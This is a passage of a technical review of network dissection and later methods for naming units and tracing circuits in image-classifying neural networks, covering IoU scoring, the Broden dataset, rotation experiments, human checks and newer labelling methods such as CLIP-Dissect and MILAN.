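# Analysing circuits in vision networks with real-world images: network dissection and the work that followed

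## Units, circuits and the two kinds of test image

A neural network that classifies photographs contains millions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the network's answers are mostly right, but leaves no record of what any weight is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards, and some of them use ordinary photographs. They run a large collection through a trained network, find which internal parts respond to which visible things (trees, wheels, stripes, the colour red), and switch some of those parts off or on to see how the output changes. David Bau and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave this approach its usual form between 2017 and 2020, under the name network dissection. Later groups have used photographs to trace circuits, which are sets of parts, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out a recognisable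 piece of the network's computation.

### From pixels to activation maps

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional network works in layers, and each layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers and puts out another stack. The first stack is the image itself: three grids that hold the red, green and blue values of the pixels. To make one output grid, the layer slides a small window across the incoming stack. At each stop it multiplies the numbers under the window by a fixed set of weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and writes the total into the output grid at that position. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write the step as

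$$A^{l}_{j} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} w^{l}_{j,i} * A^{l-1}_{i} + b^{l}_{j}$$

Here $A^{l-1}_{i}$ is the $i$-th of the $C$ grids from the previous layer, $w^{l}_{j,i}$ is the small grid of weights (a kernel) that links it to output grid $j$, the star stands for the sliding operation, and $b^{l}_{j}$ is the constant. In most networks, a further step replaces negative totals with zero, and the next layer takes the result as its input.

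Each output grid is an activation map, and the part of the layer that produces it is a unit. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), describes a unit as a set of identical calculations, one for each location in the image. The activation map therefore has a value for each location, high where the photograph contains what the unit responds to and low elsewhere. Papers also call units neurons, channels, filters or feature maps. Transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, have no channels in this sense. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) treats one position in that list, called a hidden dimension, as the equivalent of a unit.

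The eight-layer network in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, for example, has 96 units in its first layer, each with a map of 55 by 55 values. Pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, shrink the maps, so the fifth layer has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13, and a last pooling step reduces these to 6 by 6. The next two layers each have 4,096 units, with one value per unit and no spatial positions. A single value in a late map depends on a large patch of the photograph, which the architecture makes 195 pixels wide after the last pooling step. Zhou and colleagues covered small squares of each photograph, at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the unit's response changed. In their scene network, the patch that mattered to the response was only about 72 pixels wide on average.

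A network's output depends on its task. A classifier outputs one score per category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) analyses VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three other layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It classifies 53.3% of them correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing.

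A generator works in the opposite direction, from numbers to a picture. The one in the same paper, a Progressive GAN, turns 512 random numbers into maps of 4 by 4, then doubles the resolution in stages until it produces a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, while the generator is trained to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. The photographs don't need labels. A unit's response in a generator helps to produce a tree in the picture, whereas in a classifier the tree causes the response.

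### The photographs

Four collections recur throughout this work. The sizes are those that Bau and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Photographs | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | one main object each, in 1,000 classes |
| Places365 | 1.80 million | scenes in 365 classes, such as ski resort or bedroom |
| LSUN kitchens | 2.21 million | indoor kitchens |
| LSUN outdoor churches | 1.26 million | the outsides of church buildings |

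Places365 also holds out 36,500 labelled photographs, 100 per class, for testing. *LSUN* (2015) describes the pipeline behind the LSUN numbers, in which a deep network and people share the labelling.

The same kinds of photograph are used to train a network and later to probe it, and the training set affects what the units respond to. When Zhou and colleagues trained one architecture on ImageNet, which contains many animal photographs, 15 of the 256 units in its last pooling layer responded to dogs. Generators take no photograph as input, so researchers examine the images they produce, which imitate photographs.

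### How units got their names

This line of work began with a 2014 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture twice, once on ImageNet and once on 2.4 million photographs from an earlier version of Places with 205 scene classes. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, cut each down to the region of strong response, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers typed a name for what the images had in common, marked the ones that did not fit, and placed the name in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. They also had to reject a few decoy images, to which the unit responded negatively, before they could submit the task.

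In the early layers, the workers mostly named colours and simple patterns. Based on the names they gave, 15 units in the last pooling layer of the scene network detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. The network was trained only on scene labels, not on labels for objects such as lamps.

Zhou and colleagues then asked why the units detected these objects and not others. Using photographs in which people had marked every object, they counted how often each kind of object was the most useful one for recognising a scene class. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected each object, while the object's frequency in the photographs had a correlation of 0.54. Usefulness for the task seems to matter more than frequency, though two correlations are not enough to prove it.

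The naming has limits too. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether these detected textures or parts of objects, or had not finished learning. Names based on the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly also leave out the far larger number of photographs that activate it moderately.

Paying people to name every unit is impractical when comparing many networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used images already labelled with objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. A program measures how well the regions that excite a unit overlap the regions with each label, then names the unit after the best match. The same images can be used to name every unit in every layer of any convolutional network. But the set of labels is fixed, so a unit that responds to something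 outside it scores badly, even if its preference is clear to a person.

### Natural and synthetic images

Natural images, meaning photographs from a dataset such as ImageNet, show what excites a unit among the pictures a network actually meets. Because a dataset holds weak cases as well as strong ones, they also show how the response falls off. But objects in photographs often appear together, which makes it hard to tell which one a unit responds to. A wheel nearly always has road beneath it, so a unit that responds to wheels and a unit that responds to the dark strip under them would pick out many of the same pictures. Synthetic inputs show which property of an image is enough to excite the unit. A researcher either draws them to a pattern, such as a curve of known angle, or uses feature visualization, an optimisation procedure that starts from random noise and alters it step by step until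 the unit responds as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that optimisation separates causes from things that merely occur with them, but concedes that it tends to yield one extreme example where a dataset yields many different ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) recommend using both, the optimised image to establish the cause and the photographs to check for a second, unrelated kind of trigger. Natural images have the better record of helping people predict a unit's responses, since participants in the experiments of Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, did so more accurately from them.

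### Removing a group of units, or keeping only that group

Either kind of image can show what a unit responds to, but to find out whether the rest of the network uses that response, researchers have to intervene. The basic intervention is ablation, in which they set a unit's whole activation map to zero, or to a typical value such as its average, and run the same images again without retraining or changing anything else. The opposite intervention keeps only the chosen units and silences all the others in the layer.

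In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer one at a time and, for each of the 365 scene classes, ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell. They then removed the top 20 together and, in a separate run, removed the other 492 so that only the 20 remained. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured the final accuracy on held-out photographs, so that a unit could not look important only because of the particular images used to choose it.

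Removing a group of units tests whether the network needs it, and keeping only that group tests whether it is enough. If two groups carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, although either would be enough on its own. A group can also be necessary but not enough on its own. Setting units to zero may also give later layers combinations of values that never occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from that rather than from the lost information. This is why a typical value is used instead of zero.

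Studies of circuits use the same two tests under other names. Faithfulness is how much of the network's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working. Kwon and colleagues also test completeness, by which they mean that every unit in the circuit is necessary for the task.

With a classifier, either test produces a change in scores. Bau calls such evidence circumstantial, because we cannot directly observe what a classifier perceives after a unit is removed. A generator outputs an image, so the effect of removing a unit is visible.

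### Circuits, by wiring and by use

Bau's early work is confined to single layers. The 2017 paper scores units one at a time, and although the 2020 paper switches off hundreds at once, they all belong to the same layer. Such experiments can show that a unit for snow matters to the recognition of ski resorts, but not which earlier units make it respond or how later units use its response. The last main chapter of Bau's thesis does examine the weights, on the reasoning that a network's rules must lie there, and edits them in a generator so that the towers it produces have trees instead of pointed roofs. But other groups did most of the work of tracing connections from layer to layer, and the word "circuit" acquired its two meanings in their papers.

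The first is structural. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a piece of the network's graph, made up of features (units or combinations of units) and the weights that join them. In a convolutional network, two units are linked by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, which a person can read. If a weight is positive, activity in the earlier unit at that position raises the later unit's response, and if it is negative, activity there lowers the response. In one network they found a car unit linked in this way to units for wheels at the bottom of the grid and for car windows at the top. Reading weights requires no images, but the reader must already know what the units at both ends respond to, and that knowledge usually comes from images.

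The second meaning of "circuit" is functional. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a handful of pictures of a concept and ask which units influence which others as the network processes them. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, they multiply the earlier unit's activation by the later unit's sensitivity to it, then average the product over the pictures. The strongest links form the circuit.

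A connection with a large weight can still have little effect. If a unit does not respond to pictures of cars, a large weight from it contributes nothing to recognising cars. Hamblin and colleagues describe another case, in which a strong connection makes almost no difference to the unit of interest because its only route there passes through a very weak one. Their method can keep the connections a unit needs across thousands of assorted photographs, or the smaller set it needs for a few particular ones, so the same unit has different functional circuits for different sets of pictures.

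How much a circuit has to explain is also unsettled. Rajaram and colleagues require only that it build some intermediate representation that later affects the output, not that it account for most of what the network does. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) summarise the common practice as a search for the components (units or connections, depending on the method) that are necessary or sufficient, or both, for a behaviour on a chosen set of examples. They warn that the resulting circuit depends heavily on which examples are chosen. Swapping a few photographs for others of the same thing can change the circuit unpredictably, and a circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water.

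## Scoring single units against labelled images

Network dissection names units by calculating how well each one outlines a particular kind of thing in photographs. In the 2017 version, Bau and colleagues treated each unit as a crude outlining tool and measured how well its outline matched the thing.

### The Broden images

No single collection of labelled images covered enough concepts, so Bau and colleagues merged five into one dataset, Broden (from "broadly and densely labeled"). A program then labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

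| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | computed from the pixels | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues count 1,197 concepts, fewer than the sum of the rows (1,376), perhaps because some words appear in more than one category. They merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", removed 29 words as too general (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

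### From activation map to label

For each unit $k$ the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image through the network and keep the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Pool the values from all positions of all the maps, and find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of them.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label outlines by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring values.
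4. Mark every pixel at which the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. In image $x$, the marked pixels form the unit's active region, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare that region with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry concept $c$, and add up the results over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts pixels that are both active and labelled $c$, and the denominator counts pixels that are either. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The sums include only images with labels of the same category as $c$, so that images without material labels, for example, don't lower a unit's score for a material.

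A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the label of the one with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units for dogs add only one to the score.

### What the cut-off lets through

Suppose a unit is active on 50 pixels, a concept covers 80, and 10 pixels belong to both. The union has 50 + 80 − 10 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 10/120, or 8.3%, about twice the cut-off. The unit gets the label even though 80% of its active area lies outside the concept and it is inactive on 70 of the concept's 80 pixels.

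The IoU threshold of 0.04 is well above chance overlap, even though it sounds lax. If a unit's active region fell at random on 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covered 5% of them, the IoU would be a little under 0.005, about a ninth of the threshold. The example units on Bau and colleagues' project page, for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, score between 0.058 and 0.293.

How much the cut-off demands depends on how common the concept is. Let the active region cover a share $a$ of the pixels and the concept a larger share $q$. The intersection cannot exceed $a$ and the union cannot be smaller than $q$, so

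$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{a}{q}$$

With $a$ at 0.005, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't reach the 0.04 cut-off even if every active pixel lies on it. This limit is approximate, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in the images that carry a given category of label. The required overlap falls quickly for smaller concepts. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, 81% of the unit's active region has to lie on it, compared with 42% for a concept that covers 5% and 12% for one that covers 1%. The cut-off is therefore strict for large surfaces such as sky or wall and lenient for small objects. Colours are an awkward case, because every pixel is assigned one of eleven colour names, so each colour covers 9% of the pixels on average.

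The choice of a 0.5% threshold affects the labels that units receive. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the work, varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. Tightening it reduced the number of objects found, and loosening it gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. One unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both became "brown" detectors once the threshold was loose enough. A label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, and including weaker ones might change the label. The IoU cut-off seems to matter less for comparing networks. Moving it changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same.

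### Does the single unit matter?

Labelling units one by one makes sense only if individual units are more meaningful than mixtures of units. At each position in a photograph, a layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures looked just as meaningful as individual units.

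Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer's space represent meaningful concepts, so the units' axes are no better than any others. The second is that meaningful directions are rare and training happens to align them with the units. Rotating the axes should change which concepts are found but not how many if the first hypothesis is right, and should reduce the number if the second is right.

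They took the last of the five convolutional layers (conv5) in AlexNet, an early classifier, trained on 205 scene classes. They drew a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates the layer's 256-dimensional space without stretching it, and applied network dissection to the rotated layer $Qf(x)$ as if its new axes were units. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original $f(x)$. They also tried partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the number of unique detectors fell further as the rotation grew. These results fit the second hypothesis but not the first.

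The rotation destroys no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then $g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$, which first undoes the rotation, gives exactly the same outputs from the rotated layer as $g$ gave from the original. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated values. They took an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of the Places365 test photographs correctly, froze its lower layers and retrained its top layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original values and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both, more steeply for Places365, where it had started higher.

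A network can be equally accurate with or without units that people can name. However, the experiment compared units only with random directions, and a direction found by searching may match a concept better than any unit does. Top images can also mislead people about how well a unit matches a concept. After the rotation, the mixture that best matched heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU with heads over the whole dataset was lower than the original unit's.

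### The check against people

To test the labels, Zhou and colleagues used the same AlexNet and the descriptions of its units that workers had written for the 2014 study. A unit counted as interpretable if other workers accepted its description. For each interpretable unit, raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether it came from a person or from network dissection.

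| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Raters accept the human description | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Raters accept the network dissection label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels improve with depth but score lower overall than the human ones at every layer. At conv5 the gap is much smaller for objects (75% against 90%) than for textures (39% against 96%), and for scenes the automatic labels do slightly better (86% against 81%). In the first layer, Broden's colour and texture labels fit only a minority of the units that people could describe.

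The check also can't detect a label that is too broad, because the raters see only strongly activating images (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*). If a unit responds to dogs and cats but not to bears or flamingos, "animal" fits all its top images as well as "pet" does. The 71% therefore shows that the label fits the images that excite the unit, but doesn't show whether other images of the same thing excite it too.

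### What changes the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues used the number of unique detectors to compare networks. Their comparisons date from 2017, and all use networks of that period.

In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, and object and part detectors appear mostly in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of deeper networks.

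**Architecture.** ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks with more layers generally had more detectors. But the larger networks also have more units in that layer, and when Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet objects, which fits the 2014 finding that scene classifiers learn to detect the objects that make up scenes. But the labels may account for part of the difference. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) notes that Broden contains the names of 267 of the 365 Places365 classes but lacks the ImageNet labels, so a unit that detects a particular breed of dog has no exact label to match.

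Bau and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as reordering the shuffled pieces of a picture or predicting the sound for a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network to write captions for photographs, and it developed many object detectors.

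**Training conditions.** Three runs from different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, which randomly silences units, gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply cut the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate freely during training, much as in their rotation experiment. This can't be the full explanation, since ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout and still has the most unique detectors.

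*Network Dissection* also tested a version of AlexNet with the fully connected layers removed and conv5 widened from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, while the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more.

Comparing a unit's labels at different points in training also shows how its concept changes. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places365, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept, and 135 did when they retrained a Places365 network on ImageNet. Among the units that changed, one switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and others switched from dogs to horses or cows. The old and new concepts often shared a colour, texture or shape.

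### A segmentation network in place of hand labels

Broden limits the method to images that people have outlined. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues instead used a segmentation model, trained on the ADE scenes to assign each pixel to an object, part or material. This let them score units on the held-out Places365 photographs and on generated pictures, which nobody had outlined by hand. They also widened the activated region from the top 0.5% of positions to the top 1%. Because they kept the IoU cut-off at 4%, this raised the maximum size of a concept that a unit could match from 12.5% of the pixels to 25%.

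They report 1,825 concepts, but their breakdown (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours) adds up to 1,823. For each object class they added four part classes, for the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object. These halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

The outlines now contain the segmentation model's mistakes. Its average IoU against human outlines is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's low score can therefore come from a poor match to the concept, inaccurate outlines, or both. These figures also give a scale for judging the units' scores, since even a network built to outline objects averages only 23.4% on them.

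Bau and colleagues found units for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. The number of objects was highest in that layer, while the number of parts peaked two layers earlier, at 25.

Bau and colleagues' main example is unit 150, which responds to airplanes. None of the 365 scene labels is "airplane". The nearest are airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway, and photographs of these don't always contain an airplane. The unit's IoU with the segmented airplanes is 9.0%. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose images the network had not seen in training. They classified an image as containing an airplane if the unit's highest value anywhere in the map exceeded 23.4. This separated ImageNet's two airplane classes (airliner and warplane) from the other classes with a balanced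 accuracy of 85.6%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it. It weights both groups equally, regardless of their size. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's thousand classes, or about 0.2% of its images. If both rates happened to be 85.6%, then among 100,000 images about 171 of the 200 airplanes would pass the threshold, along with some 14,400 images of other things. The test is good evidence that airplanes excite the unit on photographs from a different source, but weaker evidence that the unit responds mainly to airplanes. In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, balanced accuracy can't expose a label that is too narrow. If unit 150 also responded to buses and ships, "airplane" would still score nearly as high. Such responses do lower IoU, so the unit's 9.0% IoU is the more informative figure, though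 it looks less impressive.

Whether the classifier uses units like this one to recognise scenes is a matter for ablation.

### Limits that the authors state

The method's most serious limit is its fixed list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues note that it lacks concepts that are hard to name, such as "the corner of a room". The list can also be too coarse, so a unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools overlaps only a little with "chair" and may not count as a detector at all. In one case the program gave a close but inexact label, naming a unit "crosswalk" when people had described it as "horizontal lines".

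Network dissection has three further limitations. It scores units one at a time, so it misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly. A unit may not be centred on the image patch it depends on, which can shift its enlarged activation map by a few pixels. The number of unique detectors may favour large networks.

A layer with few detectors may therefore represent few concepts, concepts that Broden does not label, or concepts spread over several units.

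### Labels without a fixed list

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), dropped the list altogether. Their system, MILAN, writes a phrase for each unit. To train it they took about 20,000 units from seven networks, cut out the regions of the 15 images that excited each unit most, and asked three people per unit to describe what the regions had in common. MILAN learned from these 60,000 descriptions to estimate two things: how likely a person is to use description $d$ for a set of regions $E$, and how likely a person is to use $d$ for any unit at all. It chooses the description with the highest value of

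$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term penalises phrases that would fit almost any unit, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty. The resulting description can be more specific than any label in Broden. For example, one unit in a scene network responds to grass only when animals are nearby, a condition that a phrase can include but the label "grass" leaves out.

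On four networks held out of training, MILAN's phrases were closer in meaning to people's descriptions than network dissection's labels were, with similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN makes different kinds of mistakes from network dissection, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes, using vague phrases like "similar color patterns", and describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Kopf and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy* that MILAN's dependence on its training descriptions limits its use on tasks unlike the ones those descriptions cover.

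Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, labels units without anyone having to outline or label an image. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the picture. CLIP-Dissect first computes how well every probe image matches every word on a list, which gives each word a profile across the images. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and gives the unit the word whose profile best fits those activations. The label still has to come from the list, but the list can contain any text (they used the 20,000 most common English words).

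CLIP-Dissect tested its labels on final-layer units, whose correct names are known because each unit stands for a class. On the 267 units of a Places365 network whose class names appear in Broden, it found the exact name for 58% and network dissection for 44%, although only network dissection used labelled outlines. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as its list, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the final units of an ImageNet network correctly. It could also name some units after things absent from the probe images. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dog classes, it gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog units. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours.

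Those units are easy, however, because training forced each of them to match one class. For 500 randomly chosen units, Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions a good match in 65.5% of cases. CLIP-Dissect also averages over the activation map, so it ignores where in the image a unit responds, which makes simple patterns harder to name. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a method that keeps the location. The method scores overlap as network dissection does, but takes the outlines from segmentation models that accept any word.

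### What evaluations of the labels found

By 2025 there were a dozen or so labelling methods, each with its own measure of success. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng collected 18 measures from the literature and tested whether each measure's score falls when a correct concept is made too narrow or too broad. They made the concept too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, and too broad by adding as many false labels as there were true ones.

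Most measures failed at least one test, usually because real concepts are rare and a change in a few images hardly affects the score. The yes-or-no rating of top images, the usual human check, never fell when the researchers added false labels. IoU passed both tests, as did correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU, which Bau and colleagues chose in 2017, therefore did better in these tests than many of the measures that replaced it. When the researchers scored units with known concepts, correlation was best at separating right from wrong labels (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect), somewhat ahead of IoU (0.81). They suggest that part of the difference comes from reducing activations to "active" or "inactive", which loses information.

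In a follow-up, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) scored each unit's label by the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the named concept across the ImageNet validation images. They first used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to judge which images contained the concept, and then paid people to do the same for the five best labelling methods. Choosing carefully which images to show and how to combine noisy answers cut the cost of the human judgements from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

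The comparison also included four other methods. INVERT searches the names of dataset classes. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to summarise a unit's top images. MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test its guesses. Linear Explanations searches for the concepts that best predict a unit's activation over its whole range. The table gives the correlations when each method is limited to one concept or description per unit.

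| Method | ResNet-50, judged by SigLIP | Vision transformer, judged by SigLIP | Average of both, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

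Network dissection does badly in this test, which the researchers attribute to its label list. The list lacks the animal species that late units of an ImageNet network respond to. The method was also at a disadvantage on the transformer units, which each had a single value instead of an activation map, so the researchers had to give it a map with the same value everywhere. They expect it would do better on early layers or on networks trained on Places365.

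All the correlations are low, including the winner's. A correlation of 0.19 means that the presence of the named concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which lowers the figure somewhat, but no method scores above 0.30 even with SigLIP's judgements. The language-model methods write fluent, detailed descriptions but score lower than a simple search over a list. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to uneven quality and to using only the images that activate a unit most, which makes the descriptions too specific to cover its weaker responses. One word is often not enough to describe a unit, and allowing several concepts per unit helped Linear Explanations reach 0.35 on the transformer.

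There is also the question of how many images a label needs. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for the concept that fits a given network output, and borrow the standard bounds on error. For IoU, with one activation value and one yes-or-no label per image, the measured score is within

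$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. Searching a list of concepts gives chance more opportunities, so $\delta$ has to be divided by the length of the list. For 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, pinning every IoU to within 0.02, half the cut-off, would take about 13,500 such images per concept. The bound is a worst case and pixel-level scoring differs in detail, but Broden has on average 38 images per scene and 140 per texture, so the names of rare concepts rest on thin evidence. Yan and colleagues propose running the labelling many times on resampled images and reporting a set of candidate concepts in place of one name.

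*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also produces open-ended labels, using a loop in which a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average response to the pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept, ten times over. For one unit, the starting list suggested "pool table", and the loop found "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. On average, the predefined vocabularies had missed 25% of the concepts the loop found, which gives a rough measure of the limit Bau and colleagues stated in 2017.

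LINE also scored far above other methods on the benchmark from *CoSy*, which measures whether generated pictures of the label excite the unit more than other images do. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet it reached 0.97 out of 1, and the next best method reached 0.88. This result should be discounted somewhat, because LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures excite the unit, which is much the same as what the benchmark measures. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also found that the benchmark's two measures favour labels that are too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues report correlation as well, on which LINE had the best average but scored below Describe-and-Dissect on both networks trained on Places365. Measuring how much of a unit's activity on ordinary photographs the label covers requires a test on those photographs.

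## Concepts carried by combinations of units

Even the best one-concept labels explain only a few per cent of the variation in a unit's responses to photographs. Limitations of the labelling methods may be part of the reason. But a single unit may also be the wrong thing to label, if a layer spreads each concept over several units and uses each unit for several concepts.

### The dispute over object detectors

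Papers on single units often call them "object detectors". Gale, Martin and colleagues tested whether this description is accurate in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They passed about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They recorded the responses of 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7), and applied several measures of selectivity to the same units.

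Unit 1199 in fc6 responds to Monarch butterflies, and its scores range from nearly perfect to very poor.

| Measure | What it measures | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | how far the average response to the class exceeds the average response to everything else | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | recall plus specificity minus 1, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
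| Recall at the top-60 threshold | share of all Monarch photographs among those 60 | 0.05 |

Recall is the share of a class's photographs that lie above a threshold, and specificity is the share of all other photographs that lie below it. Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) is $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the unit's average response to class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average response to the rest.

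Unit 1199 is a Monarch detector by the precision measure, which Zhou and colleagues used in 2014 with a cut-off of 0.75, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most show Monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs don't activate it at all. No unit in the three layers responded more to every photograph of one class than to any photograph outside it. The unit that came closest, also a Monarch unit, responded more to 8% of the Monarch photographs than to any other class's photographs.

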